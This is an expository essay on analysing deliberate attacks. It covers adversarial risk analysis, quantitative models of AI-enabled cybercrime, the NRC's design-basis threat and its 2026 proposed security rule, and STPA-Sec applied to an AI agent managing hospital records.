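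Unlike these predictions, the limit of 28.6 on the defender's expected loss does not depend on the attacker's goals. She loses the same amount on average whether he wants to do as much damage as possible, has a grudge against the owner of B, or picks a target by tossing a coin. Critics of attack probabilities can accept this part of the analysis because it follows Brown and Cox's recommendation to choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

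The limit holds only if the attacker cannot see where the guard is before choosing a target. An attacker who can see this will always strike the unguarded target, and the random plan then loses about 57 on average. In that case the defender would do better to leave the guard at A permanently and lose 40.

### Using what the defender knows

The drawback of planning for the worst case is that the defender ignores anything she knows about the attacker. If she were certain that he wanted only A, she could guard A every night and lose nothing. *Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Rios and Banks, 2009) combines statistical risk analysis with game theory to use such knowledge.

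Standard game theory often assumes that each side knows the other's goals and beliefs, or at least that both start from the same probabilities about them. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides try to conceal what they know. Analysts use adversarial risk analysis to advise only one side. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe the method in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*. The analyst states her beliefs about the opponent's goals, abilities and way of reasoning, then solves the problem from his point of view.

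In the guard example, suppose the defender knows that the attacker values A at 100 but doesn't know how much he values B, so she treats every value from 0 to 100 as equally likely. She also thinks he expects to find the guard at A five nights in seven. To him, a strike on A is then worth 100 × 2/7, or about 28.6, and a strike on B is worth 5/7 of whatever B is worth to him. He prefers B if he values it at more than 40, so she estimates a 60% chance of an attack on B and a 40% chance of an attack on A.

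Given these probabilities, the expected loss is 24 if she guards A every night, 40 if she guards B, and still 28.6 if she chooses at random. She should therefore guard A, and the estimate does not have to be very accurate, because guarding A is best as long as the chance of an attack on A is above 2/7, or about 29%.

But the attacker may predict this. If he expects the guard to be at A every night, he will strike B, so the defender has to consider what he thinks she will do, then what he thinks she thinks he will do, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua add levels until the defender has no more information to put into them. At the last level, she uses a probability distribution that assumes as little as possible, then checks whether her decision depends on it.

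Their own example concerns undercover marshals on aircraft. The US Department of Homeland Security must decide whether to put marshals on all flights without knowing whether terrorists will attempt a hijacking. In the example, an attempt succeeds 10% of the time with marshals on board and 80% of the time without them. The department scores the possible outcomes as follows:

| | No successful hijacking | Successful hijacking |
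|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 80 | 0 |
| No marshals | 100 | 10 |

With these scores, marshals are the better choice if the chance of an attempt is above about 31%. To estimate that chance, the department considers two classes of attacker, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. It gives each class a range of possible goals and of opinions about the chance of success. It believes that attackers in the more likely class can analyse the department's decision. It does not know how those in the other class would reason, but thinks they expect marshals on board. The analyst can then draw many possible attackers from these ranges, work out whether each would attempt a hijacking, and use the share who would as the estimated probability of an attempt.

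### Risk per attempt

Some security decisions do not require an attack frequency. The analyst assumes an attempted attack, estimates the chance that it succeeds, and multiplies that by the damage. The result is a conditional risk, the expected loss per attempt, like the 28.6 in the guard example.

Suppose a successful attack on a plant would cost $10 billion, and a stronger door cuts the chance of success from 10% to 2%. The door saves $800 million per attempt on average. If it costs $4 million a year, it is worth buying as long as somebody tries at least once in 200 years. The owner still has to judge whether attempts are that common, but this is easier than estimating their exact frequency. Rios and Rios Insua describe a similar approach by Detlof von Winterfeldt and Terrence O'Sullivan, who studied the defence of airliners against shoulder-fired missiles by varying the uncertain inputs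 in a simple decision tree.

A conditional risk is only meaningful for a stated attacker, though. Guards who stop nine out of ten lone intruders might stop no teams that include a former employee. An owner can get a low figure by assuming a weak attacker, so a regulator who uses conditional risk has to specify the attacker.

Vital area identification uses the fault trees from a PRA without their probabilities. The analyst looks for the smallest sets of equipment that a saboteur would have to disable to damage the core, and then for the rooms that contain them. At the two-pump plant, one such set consists of the normal cooling system, pump A and pump B. Suppose the separate power cables for all three run through one room. The plant can still meet the single-failure criterion, because the failure of any one cable leaves the other two systems working. But a saboteur in the cable room can cut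 all three cables, so access to that room is enough to damage the core.

To stop every such attack, the owner must protect at least one room from each set. Strong protection for the cable room and pump A's room would be enough, and pump B's room could have an ordinary lock. Protecting a room is expensive because NRC rules require at least two physical barriers between an outsider and vital equipment.

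The analyst has to adapt the fault tree before using it this way. A PRA may leave out a thick steel tank because it almost never breaks by chance, and the software may discard combinations of failures that are too rare to affect the total. A saboteur with explosives can break the tank or cause the rare combination, so the analyst has to put both back into the analysis.

### Quantitative models of AI risk

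A fault tree requires a list of parts and the connections between them. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that an engineer can estimate the reliability of a power grid from its generators, lines and breakers, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts in this way. They add that a model's decision-making is opaque and can change with retraining, and that the system might discover ways to fail that its designers did not list.

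Their method keeps the causal chains of a PRA, but assessors find hazards by going through a list of the system's aspects, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields and the tools it can use, and tracing how each could lead to harm in society. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example a factor of ten wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

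Broad bands avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows quickly when a scenario has several steps. If each of three steps has a probability between one in 10 and one in 100, the probability of all three could be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in a million. A regulator with a limit of one in 100,000 could not tell whether the system had passed.

Touzet and colleagues argue that AI developers mostly publish measurements of what their models can do, which can inform a risk estimate but don't themselves estimate harm. They also think published scenarios seldom cover the whole chain from a dangerous capability to actual harm. They cite work by OpenAI and by Luca Righetti on how AI might help someone create a biological threat, and consider such work useful but not comprehensive.

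There is a much more complete model for cybercrime. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the economic damage in nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they used the formula

annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

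In an invented example, 100 attackers who each try 20 times a year, succeed 1% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success would cost their victims $10 million a year. If AI raised the number of attackers to 150, each attacker's attempts to 30 a year and the chance of success to 2%, the annual loss would be $45 million. No single factor more than doubles, but together the changes multiply the annual loss by 4.5.

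Murray and colleagues first estimated each input for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help. They used past cases and data from security companies, government agencies and police. One specialist reviewed each model. To estimate the chance of success, they divided the attacks into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of 14 tactics that intruders use, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. The attacker has to succeed at every step, so the model multiplies the probabilities of success at each step, assuming that the previous step has worked. This allows for some dependence between steps, which the simple calculation for the two pumps does not.

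Murray and colleagues then estimated how much AI changes these inputs, using the benchmarks Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They asked experts to suppose that an AI system could solve a particular benchmark task and to estimate, for example, how many people would attempt the attack or how likely they would be to succeed. The experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in that range. They then discussed and revised their answers.

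The team invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Collecting their estimates was slow because a single scenario called for up to 50 from each expert, so they covered only one, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. A computer then drew thousands of possible values from the estimates to produce a range of results for each scenario.

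The AI systems available in October 2025 increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for phishing by amateurs. The estimates fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers. The fall is also partly an artefact of the method, because the model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates, which lowered the average.

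The experts and the language model disagreed most about quantities with no natural upper limit. In the ransomware scenario, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the model's. The average of the experts' estimates lay above the middle half of the results, which means a few extreme possibilities accounted for much of it. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without it, and the expert may have overlooked the original estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

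The model does not represent attackers or victims making choices. Experts supply the number of attackers and attempts, as in the approach that Ezell and colleagues defended, and the victims do not improve their defences. Murray and colleagues left defences out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (Rios Insua, Couce-Vieira and colleagues, 2019) had already extended adversarial risk analysis to this field, so a model in which both sides respond is at least possible.

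For a licensing body, the treatment of the AI developer's own safeguards is a more serious gap. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can get past these safeguards, because even the leading models remain open to jailbreaks. The estimated risk is therefore the same for a well-protected model as for an unprotected one with the same abilities, even though an applicant would have to demonstrate that its model is protected. They suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to the formula, but that probability would also have to be estimated.

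### Attackers' goals and the record of events

Adversarial risk analysis is most convincing when the attacker's goals are simple. Ransomware gangs want money, and analysts can estimate roughly what a ransom is worth to them. The goals of a terrorist group or a disgruntled employee are harder to know, and a small mistake about them can reverse the advice. In the guard example, suppose an informant tells the defender that the attacker values B at slightly more than 40. The model then predicts an attack on B, so she moves the guard there. If the true value is slightly less than 40, he attacks A and she loses 100. She could have kept her expected loss at 28.6 by ignoring the informant and choosing at random.

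People also do not always choose the best option. *Robust Adversarial Risk Analysis* notes that people's behaviour sometimes does not fit two common assumptions: that they maximise their expected benefit, and that each side knows the other is rational. It proposes defences that work reasonably well across a range of possibilities. *Modeling Opponents in Adversarial Risk Analysis* (Rios Insua, Banks and Rios, 2016) allows for several types of opponent, including one who acts at random. Allowing for a random attacker need not change the defender's decision. If the defender in the earlier example thinks there is an even chance that the attacker tosses a coin, her estimate of the probability of an attack on A rises from 40% to 45%, and she still guards A.

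There is little evidence on whether such predictions come true. The marshal and container examples illustrate methods without testing them against real attacks. Murray and colleagues checked whether the experts whose estimates were furthest from the group's average also gave the widest ranges, as people aware of their own uncertainty should. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8, averaging 0.38. This measures consistency, and they acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the truth. They had no objective data linking benchmark scores to changes in real attacks.

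Forecasts of cybercrime are easier to test than forecasts of reactor sabotage. There are many attackers and frequent attacks, so a forecast of next year's ransomware losses could be checked, and one gang's retirement would hardly affect the total. But the data are poor, because criminals seldom reveal failed attempts and victims often keep quiet about successful ones. Even a correct forecast of the total would not show how much of it was due to AI. Experiments that compare attackers with and without AI could measure part of the effect, but Murray and colleagues note that such experiments are expensive and that nobody could run a realistic one on state espionage.

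*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. If two applicants submitted risk figures today, they might therefore have added up different sets of scenarios.

Numerical estimates about attackers are easier to justify for choosing between safeguards than for deciding whether a system is safe enough. If an applicant overestimates the number of attackers by a factor of ten, the estimated benefits of two safeguards against those attackers will both be ten times too high, but the better safeguard will still rank higher. If the licence depends on keeping expected harm below a fixed limit, the same mistake could lead the regulator to refuse a safe system, and an equally large underestimate could lead it to approve a dangerous one.

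## The case for a regulator-defined adversary

A regulator that cannot estimate how often people will attack a plant can instead describe an attacker and require every plant to be able to stop that attacker. The NRC has done this since the 1970s. Its description, the design-basis threat, plays roughly the same role in security as the design-basis accident does in safety. The owner must show that the plant can withstand the attack, however unlikely it is. The NRC defines the same attacker for all comparable plants, so an owner cannot assume a weak one.

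Suppose the NRC specified five attackers with rifles and explosives, helped by one employee. At the two-pump plant, they would need 12 minutes after reaching the fence to destroy the normal cooling system and both pumps. An alarm on the fence would give the guards all 12 minutes, and they need only four to take up their positions. But if the employee switched off that alarm, the guards would first learn of the attack when the attackers started to break down the last pump-room door, three minutes before they finished, and would arrive a minute late. The owner could fit a door that takes two minutes longer to break, or post guards nearer the pumps. The owner could choose either fix without knowing how likely the attack is, and inspectors could check the door, the alarm and the guards' response time.

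### What the regulations disclose

Section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Purpose and scope*, contains the public part of the threat description. It describes two threats, sabotage and the theft of material that could be used in a nuclear weapon. Power reactors generally have to guard only against sabotage, because spent fuel is too heavy, hot and radioactive to attract thieves. The NRC last revised the list of attributes in 2007, and the table compares the sabotage threat before and after that revision.

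| Attribute | Before 2007 | Since 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers and teams | "Several persons" | One group, several groups, individuals, or groups and individuals together, through one or more entry points |
| Commitment and knowledge | Well trained and dedicated | Also willing to "kill or be killed", and able to identify the equipment they need to destroy |
| Inside help | May include a knowledgeable individual | Active or passive help from an unstated number of people |
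| Weapons | Up to and including silenced automatic weapons | Including silenced automatic weapons, with no stated upper limit |
| Transport | Four-wheel-drive land vehicles | Land and water vehicles |
| Vehicle bombs | On land | On land or water, possibly combined with an armed assault |
| Cyber attack | Not listed | Listed without further detail |

The attackers can also carry explosives and incapacitating agents. Insiders might help them actively, by disabling alarms or joining the attack, or passively, by only supplying information. The NRC lists "an internal threat" separately from inside help, so a plant must also defend against an employee who acts without outside attackers.

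The public text does not give the number of attackers, the size of the bombs or the exact weapons. Those details are in separate "adversary characteristics documents", which only people with clearance and a need to know may read. An attacker who knew that the guards had prepared for five people could bring six. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice that introduced the current text, cites operational security as the reason for withholding the details.

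Secrecy also lets the NRC update the details as intelligence changes, without a public rulemaking, as long as the changes fit the public text. In 2007, industry groups objected to this and wanted the secret documents made part of the rule, so that they would have a say in any changes. Other commenters accused the agency of making rules in secret. The NRC had shown drafts to the Nuclear Energy Institute and to the states of New Jersey and Illinois, but not to the public. It replied that the secret documents were guidance, that only the public text was legally binding, and that people could comment on how many attackers a plant should face without knowing the current number. People could indeed comment on that, but they had no way to tell whether the current number was too low.

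### From Cuba to the 2007 rule

The first decision about attackers was to exclude some of them. In 1967, when people feared that Cuba might attack reactors in Florida, the Atomic Energy Commission adopted 10 CFR 50.13, a rule that applicants do not have to design a plant to withstand attack or sabotage by an enemy of the United States. Defence against a foreign military remained the government's job. Paul Siegel challenged the Commission in court, but in *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968) the D.C. Circuit held that the agency could leave enemy action and sabotage out of its review of an application to build a reactor.

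The rule left open what a plant should do about criminals and terrorists. In 1976 the NRC studied whether a federal force should guard nuclear plants and decided to rely on private guards. It then required owners to protect their plants against a stated group of attackers. These design-basis threats have been in section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations since 1979, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About NRC's Design Basis Threat Final Rule*. The old wording gave the number of attackers only as "several persons". Daniel Hirsch, president of the Committee to Bridge the Gap, and two co-authors criticised the agency's security rules in a 2003 article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They reported that for 25 years "several persons" had meant at most three attackers, acting as a single team, with no more than one insider.

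In February 1993, a man drove a station wagon through the gate at Three Mile Island and crashed into the turbine building, where guards took about four hours to find him. Less than three weeks later, terrorists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center. The NRC responded in 1994 by adding vehicles to the threat, both as transport for attackers and as bombs, and required plants to install barriers against them. Neither event was an example of the attack that the new rule addressed, because the intruder had no bomb and the bombers had not chosen a reactor. The agency combined what the two events had shown to be possible, and it did not need to estimate how often such an attack would happen.

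After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered extra security in February 2002, and in April 2003 it ordered plants to defend against a stronger threat. Owners had to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the plant, and screen employees more thoroughly. In 2005 Congress told the agency to revise the public rule and to consider 12 factors, among them suicide attacks, large coordinated teams and help from several employees. The revised rule of 2007 left out attack from the air, which the NRC considered beyond what private guards could stop.

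Some commenters asked why an organisation like al-Qaeda did not count as an enemy of the United States under the 1967 rule. The NRC answered that it defines the threat by what attackers can do, not by who they are or who sponsors them. An armed team within the defined limits is therefore the owner's responsibility even if a foreign government sent it. This makes the standard easier to apply, because a guard who sees armed people at the fence cannot tell whom they work for.

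### How many attackers?

The Committee to Bridge the Gap petitioned the NRC in 2004 to define a threat set some margin above what the September 11 attackers had shown they could do. Others argued for a number of attackers comparable to the 19 hijackers. The agency refused to match that number and explained in general terms how it had chosen its own. Analysts studied the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including a few unusually large ones. They compared the results with the few known attacks on protected sites and with terrorists' training manuals. Other federal agencies also took part.

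Even counting the attacks and attackers required judgement. The government's terrorism report for 2001 described September 11 as four separate but coordinated hijackings, which would make it four attacks by four or five people each. The FBI counted it as one act of terrorism by four coordinated teams, which would make it a single attack by 19 people.

Choosing the adversary's size also brings back a rough judgement about frequency. Suppose that 90% of past groups had eight members or fewer. A regulator who required plants to stop eight attackers would be leaving the largest 10% of groups for somebody else to stop, presumably because such groups seemed rare enough. This judgement is cruder than a probability of attack on a particular plant, and it only has to hold for the country as a whole. But it has the weakness that Brown and Cox found in attack probabilities, because a group planning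 to attack a reactor could recruit more people than past groups had needed for easier targets.

The NRC says there is "no theoretical limit" to the attacks people can imagine, so its staff consider tactics that potential attackers have used, discussed or trained for. They will therefore tend to miss a new tactic until a potential attacker shows an interest in it.

### Mock attacks

The NRC tests plants against the threat with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock attack team tries to reach and "destroy" enough equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent-fuel pool. A 2005 law codified the requirement for an exercise at each plant every three years (Congressional Research Service, 2006).

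The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025. Inspectors first walk round the site, study the guards' positions, and play through several attacks on a model of the plant. With help from members of US Special Operations Command, they use what they learn to write attack scenarios aimed at possible weaknesses. The mock attackers then carry out the scenarios against a team of the plant's guards, using electronic equipment to simulate gunfire and explosions. A second team of guards protects the plant against real attackers during the exercise.

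This kind of attack plan addresses part of the terrorism analysts' problem. The inspectors study the defences before choosing a route, as a competent attacker would, so nobody has to guess the probability that an attacker will target pump A rather than the cable room. If the owner strengthens one door, the inspectors can plan the next exercise around another.

The targets in these exercises come from the same reasoning as vital area identification, but the NRC's "target sets" can include operator actions as well as equipment, and they cover spent fuel as well as the core. The NRC calls an exercise marginal if the guards save part of a target set but lose the rest before they stop the attackers, and ineffective if the plant fails to show that its protective strategy works. The result can be "indeterminate" if the guards beat the attackers with methods that conflict with their training or that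 the plant's strategy did not anticipate.

According to the Committee to Bridge the Gap, a critic of the NRC, mock attackers at nearly half of the plants tested before 2001 simulated enough destruction to cause a meltdown, even though operators typically had six months' notice of the date and the tests assumed no more than three attackers. Critics accuse the NRC of responding to these results by trying to end the programme quietly. The NRC suspended the tests after September 2001 and was only starting to revive them, with volunteer plants, in 2003.

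The latest results are much better. The NRC's June 2026 report to Congress lists 33 exercises during 18 inspections in 2025, one of them at a fuel factory. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Bad weather and a government shutdown prevented three more. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the older one counts plants, the newer one counts exercises, and the attackers and test procedures have changed. But even if the two ineffective exercises in 2025 took place at different sites, only two of 18 sites (11%) had one, which is far below "nearly half". This is probably a real improvement, since the attackers in the current threat have more options than before.

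A plant's own result is weaker evidence. Guards who would lose one exercise in five still have a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of winning both exercises in an inspection, and the next inspection may be three years away. The exercises are better at finding particular weaknesses than at measuring how often the guards would lose. They also leave much of the threat untested, because mock armed attacks can hardly test cybersecurity, which accounted for 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants in 2025.

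### Who decides how strong the attacker is?

The main attraction of the design-basis threat is that a regulator can enforce it. An owner can dispute an estimate of attack frequency indefinitely, but has to explain what went wrong if its guards lose to the specified attackers in an exercise. The NRC calls these exercises the most realistic evaluation of a plant's defences "short of an actual attack". It can order changes, fine an owner or shut a plant down, but it uses these powers lightly after exercises. From 2018 to 2025, it rated every ineffective exercise "green", its lowest level of significance, which calls for no further regulatory action once the owner has corrected the deficiency.

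Critics mostly accept the method but object to the attacker the regulator has specified. Hirsch et al. complained in 2003 that owners lacked a clear and legally enforceable standard because the NRC had not yet approved a tougher threat. They wanted the agency to specify a stronger attacker and test every plant against that attacker.

The wording of the NRC's standard gives the critics some reason for suspicion. The agency defines the threat as the largest adversary that a private security force "can reasonably be expected" to defend against, so the definition depends on the strength of the guards as well as that of likely attackers. A flood standard written the same way would base the height of a sea wall on what a private builder could reasonably manage, and make the government responsible for protection against higher floods.

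In 2007 several commenters suspected that "reasonable" meant affordable. The NRC denied considering cost, which a 1987 court decision forbids when the agency decides what level of protection is adequate. It said it set the limit partly because the law generally restricted private guards to weapons available to civilians, and partly because the military, the police and other agencies share the job of defending important sites. It also expected guards to resist a stronger force than the threat describes, though less effectively. But the agency acknowledged that cost might affect how it expects owners to meet the requirements, as set out in its guidance and the secret documents. Outsiders cannot check how much difference cost makes because they cannot read the secret documents.

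The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the process in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006). The NRC's threat assessment staff had recommended changes to the defined threat, and the agency altered some of them before the commissioners approved the result. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, GAO thought this made it appear that the agency had relied on what the industry considered feasible to defend against, rather than on an assessment of terrorists. Outsiders could not tell whether this was true, because the commissioners had no explicit criteria that a reviewer could apply.

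In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Congress that GAO had documented inappropriate industry influence. That is a stronger claim than an appearance of influence supports. The NRC has also not always done what the industry wanted. According to the Committee to Bridge the Gap, Exelon, the owner of 17 plants, proposed in 2000 that the NRC drop the requirement to protect against insiders. The NRC kept the requirement, and in 2007 it removed the wording that had suggested a single insider.

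The NRC changed its procedure so that its threat assessment staff no longer collect the industry's views on a proposed change to the threat. Other staff now do so, but only after senior managers have seen an initial assessment. GAO lists that recommendation as implemented. GAO also wanted the commissioners to adopt explicit criteria for approving changes to the threat. The NRC argued in 2007, in response to public comments on how it defined the threat, that detailed criteria would "unnecessarily limit the Commission's judgment".

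The dispute is hard for outsiders to resolve because the official number of attackers is secret. The Committee to Bridge the Gap later cited press reports that the number had risen only slightly above the level before 2001. A regulator could keep the number secret and still publish how it chose it, for example the share of past attacks that the threat should cover. The NRC has described its data and procedure but has not disclosed the threshold it chose.

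### The proposed rule of June 2026

A regulator can also weaken or strengthen the standard without changing the attacker, by changing what he must be stopped from achieving, who must stop him, or how often the defences are tested. The NRC's proposed security rule of June 2026 would change all three, but would keep Section 73.1 as the benchmark for sabotage at power reactors. The rule is separate from the July proposal on reactor licensing, though both carry out the same executive order.

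Owners must currently prevent significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel. Under the proposal, they would have to prevent a radioactive release that exceeds the dose limits in the reactor licensing rules. The new objective suits designs that have no conventional core to melt. At an ordinary reactor, an owner might meet it even if attackers melted the fuel, as long as the containment building held. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed people nearby to very little radiation, so a similar accident caused by saboteurs would probably not exceed the dose limits. The NRC says that existing reactors would comply by continuing to prevent core damage, but owners could choose other ways to comply.

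An owner who adopted the new objective would look for "achievable target sets", which are combinations of equipment that the specified attackers could destroy and whose loss would lead to a release above the limits and could not be compensated for in time. If the owner of a new reactor showed that none existed, without relying on guards, operators or alarms, the plant would be exempt from most of the main physical security section, though other rules, such as those on cybersecurity and employee screening, would still apply where relevant. This exemption is a strong incentive to design plants that attackers cannot easily turn into a hazard. It also makes the secret details of the threat more important, because a plant with no achievable target sets might have several if the attacker were slightly stronger.

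The NRC would make other changes to staffing and training:

- The minimum of ten armed responders at a site would go, and each owner would work out how many it needs.
- Owners could rely partly or entirely on local police or other armed responders from outside. Relying on them entirely would require the Commission's prior approval.
- Tactical drills would fall from four a year to two, and each guard would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year. Each plant would still run at least one full exercise annually.

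The NRC also plans to stop running its mock attacks after the 2026–2028 cycle and to observe a single exercise run by the owner instead. According to the Committee to Bridge the Gap, the industry sought a similar move towards self-assessment before 2001. An owner's staff know the plant's weaknesses better than visiting inspectors do, but they have less reason to choose a scenario in which their own guards might lose.

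In the NRC's *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026), Chairman Ho Nieh defends the rule as a move away from the threats and technologies of the past and towards "credible risks". The agency argues that new sensors can replace prescribed lighting and cleared strips of ground, and that owners with mature training programmes need fewer fixed requirements. It estimates that the package would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, with more than 99% of the savings going to the industry. The estimate includes savings from changes that have little to do with armed attack, such as less frequent random drug testing. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) likens this range of changes to an omnibus overhaul.

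The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long campaigned for stronger reactor security, thinks the rule's real purpose is to save money. In the group's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), Edwin Lyman, who co-wrote the 2003 article with Hirsch, warns that owners could dismiss their armed responders and rely on police who have other duties and less training. He also objects that the new objective would allow a larger release than the one at Three Mile Island. The group does praise tighter protection against theft of high-assay low-enriched uranium, a fuel that many planned small reactors need and that terrorists might try to use in a weapon.

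Lyman's point about the police can be tested at the two-pump plant, where attackers need 12 minutes. Officers who took 20 minutes to arrive would be too late to stop them, unless stronger barriers delayed the attackers by at least eight more minutes. The proposal requires an owner to analyse this for its own site, so the outcome would depend on how strictly the NRC judged the analysis and whether anyone tested the police in a realistic exercise.

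The public comment period closed on 27 July 2026. As of 1 September, the NRC planned to publish the final rule on 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

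## The case for analysing accidents and attacks together

The owner of the two-pump plant must show that the core survives a broken pipe and, separately, that the guards can stop a defined group of attackers. Different specialists write and review the two analyses, under different rules. Some safety engineers consider this division a mistake. The fuel melts the same way whether pump B wore out or somebody blew it up, the same containment building has to hold the radioactive material, and the same people live downwind. These engineers would list the conditions that lead to harm, then ask how each could come about, by accident or on purpose.

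Some regulatory definitions already suit both accidents and attacks. In 2006 the NRC proposed to define a saboteur's target set as equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause significant core damage. An analyst could use the same wording for accidents.

### Where safety and security meet

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards for nuclear plants worldwide. Its panel of expert advisers on safety, with help from its security panel, wrote *The Interface Between Safety and Security at Nuclear Power Plants* (2010), usually known as INSAG-24. It argued that safety and security share a purpose, which at a power plant is to prevent a large release of radioactive material. Both also rely on layers of protection, and a single structure, such as a containment building, can both contain radioactive material and keep attackers out.

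The panel added that the acceptable risk is "presumptively the same" whether an accident or an attack starts the event. This is hard to apply if risk means probability multiplied by consequences, because the NRC had no measure of how often sabotage occurs and so left it out of its safety goals. A regulator can still set the same limit on consequences for accidents and attacks. *Modernizing Security Requirements*, the NRC's June 2026 proposal, does roughly this by borrowing dose limits from the reactor licensing rules. It would also replace the traditional security standard of "high assurance" with the safety standard of "reasonable assurance". The commissioners had decided in 2016 that the two were equivalent in practice.

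Security measures can also make accidents worse. INSAG-24 points out that barriers which delay intruders can delay operators on their way to a fault, or trap people trying to escape. During an attack, guards may keep staff out of rooms they need, and a badly placed firing position may put safety equipment in the line of fire. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost all feedwater to its steam generators, and staff hurried through the plant to restart pumps by hand. They succeeded, but NRC investigators concluded that locked doors and valves could have seriously hampered them.

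Suppose that after a loss of normal cooling at the two-pump plant, an operator has 20 minutes to start pump B by hand, and the job takes 12 minutes, including the walk. The owner fits a stronger door with an electronic lock, which delays intruders by five minutes and opens for the operator in seconds. A security reviewer would approve it, and a safety reviewer who tried it on an ordinary day might too. But in the accident being analysed, the power is out. If the lock stays shut without power and the operator needs ten minutes to fetch a key from the guards, pump B starts two minutes too late. A spare key in the control room would solve this but also help a dishonest employee, so the owner might prefer a lock with its own battery.

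The NRC's *Safety/security interface requirements for nuclear power reactors* (2009), section 73.58 of its regulations, requires American plants to look for such conflicts. Before an owner changes the plant's configuration, condition or security, it must assess and manage any harm the change could do to safety, security or the emergency plan. The duty extends to maintenance, new procedures, changes in the work of operators or guards, and new limits on access, whether planned or made at short notice. An owner that finds a possible conflict must tell the staff concerned and take steps to keep the plant both safe and secure.

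Section 73.58 applies to changes and does not require a joint analysis of the whole plant, so a conflict in the original design could go unnoticed until somebody altered something nearby. The June 2026 proposal would replace the section with a shorter version of the duty in the main physical security section, because the NRC thinks the detail belongs in guidance. New plants with no achievable target sets might then not have the interface duty, because the proposed exemption would cover most of the main security section and the NRC does not list the duty among the rules that would still apply to them. These plants would qualify for the exemption because of their design, and a later modification could undo that. Other rules on plant changes might catch the problem.

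The two IAEA panels returned to the subject in 2023 with *A Systems View of Nuclear Security and Nuclear Safety*. They observed that people had mostly worked on safety and security independently. They recommended a more integrated culture and a common glossary, and wanted more work on an integrated method of assessment. Thirteen years after INSAG-24, the field had a shared purpose and a habit of checking for conflicts, but the panels did not think it had a finished method for analysing safety and security together.

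### How STPA-Sec works

In *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory* (2014), William Young and Nancy Leveson proposed a candidate method for analysing accidents and attacks together. Their method, STPA-Sec, extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed for accidents. A fault tree shows combinations of failed parts, whereas analysts use STPA to look for commands that would put the system in a dangerous state, which can happen even when every part works as designed.

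Young and Leveson used the example of Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. The dangerous state is a centrifuge spinning too fast, and the harmful command is an order to speed up when it is already at its maximum speed. A controller might give that order because it has a false speed reading, caused by an ordinary error or, as with Stuxnet, by an attacker. A mechanical limit on the speed would protect the centrifuge in both cases.

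The same steps work for an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Suppose a hospital lets an agent maintain the server that stores its prescriptions. The agent has permission to run code there, including commands that delete old records to free space.

1. The analysts list the losses the hospital will not accept. One is that a patient dies from a wrong dose.
2. They list the states of the system that could lead to such a loss. One is that the wards are relying on a database with missing prescriptions.
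3. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. An engineer gives the agent tasks, the agent sends commands to the server, and the server returns results. A separate program copies the records to a backup every night and writes a log.
4. They take each command in turn and ask how it could produce one of the dangerous states. STPA has four standard ways, which the table applies to the delete command.
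5. They work out why the agent might give the command in that way, and what would prevent the harm.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example for deleting old prescriptions |
|---|---|
| The agent does not give it | The disk fills up and the server stops saving new prescriptions |
| The agent gives it when it should not | The records belong to patients who are still on the wards |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes records before the backup has copied them |
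| The command stops too soon or runs too long | The deletion continues past the old records into current ones |

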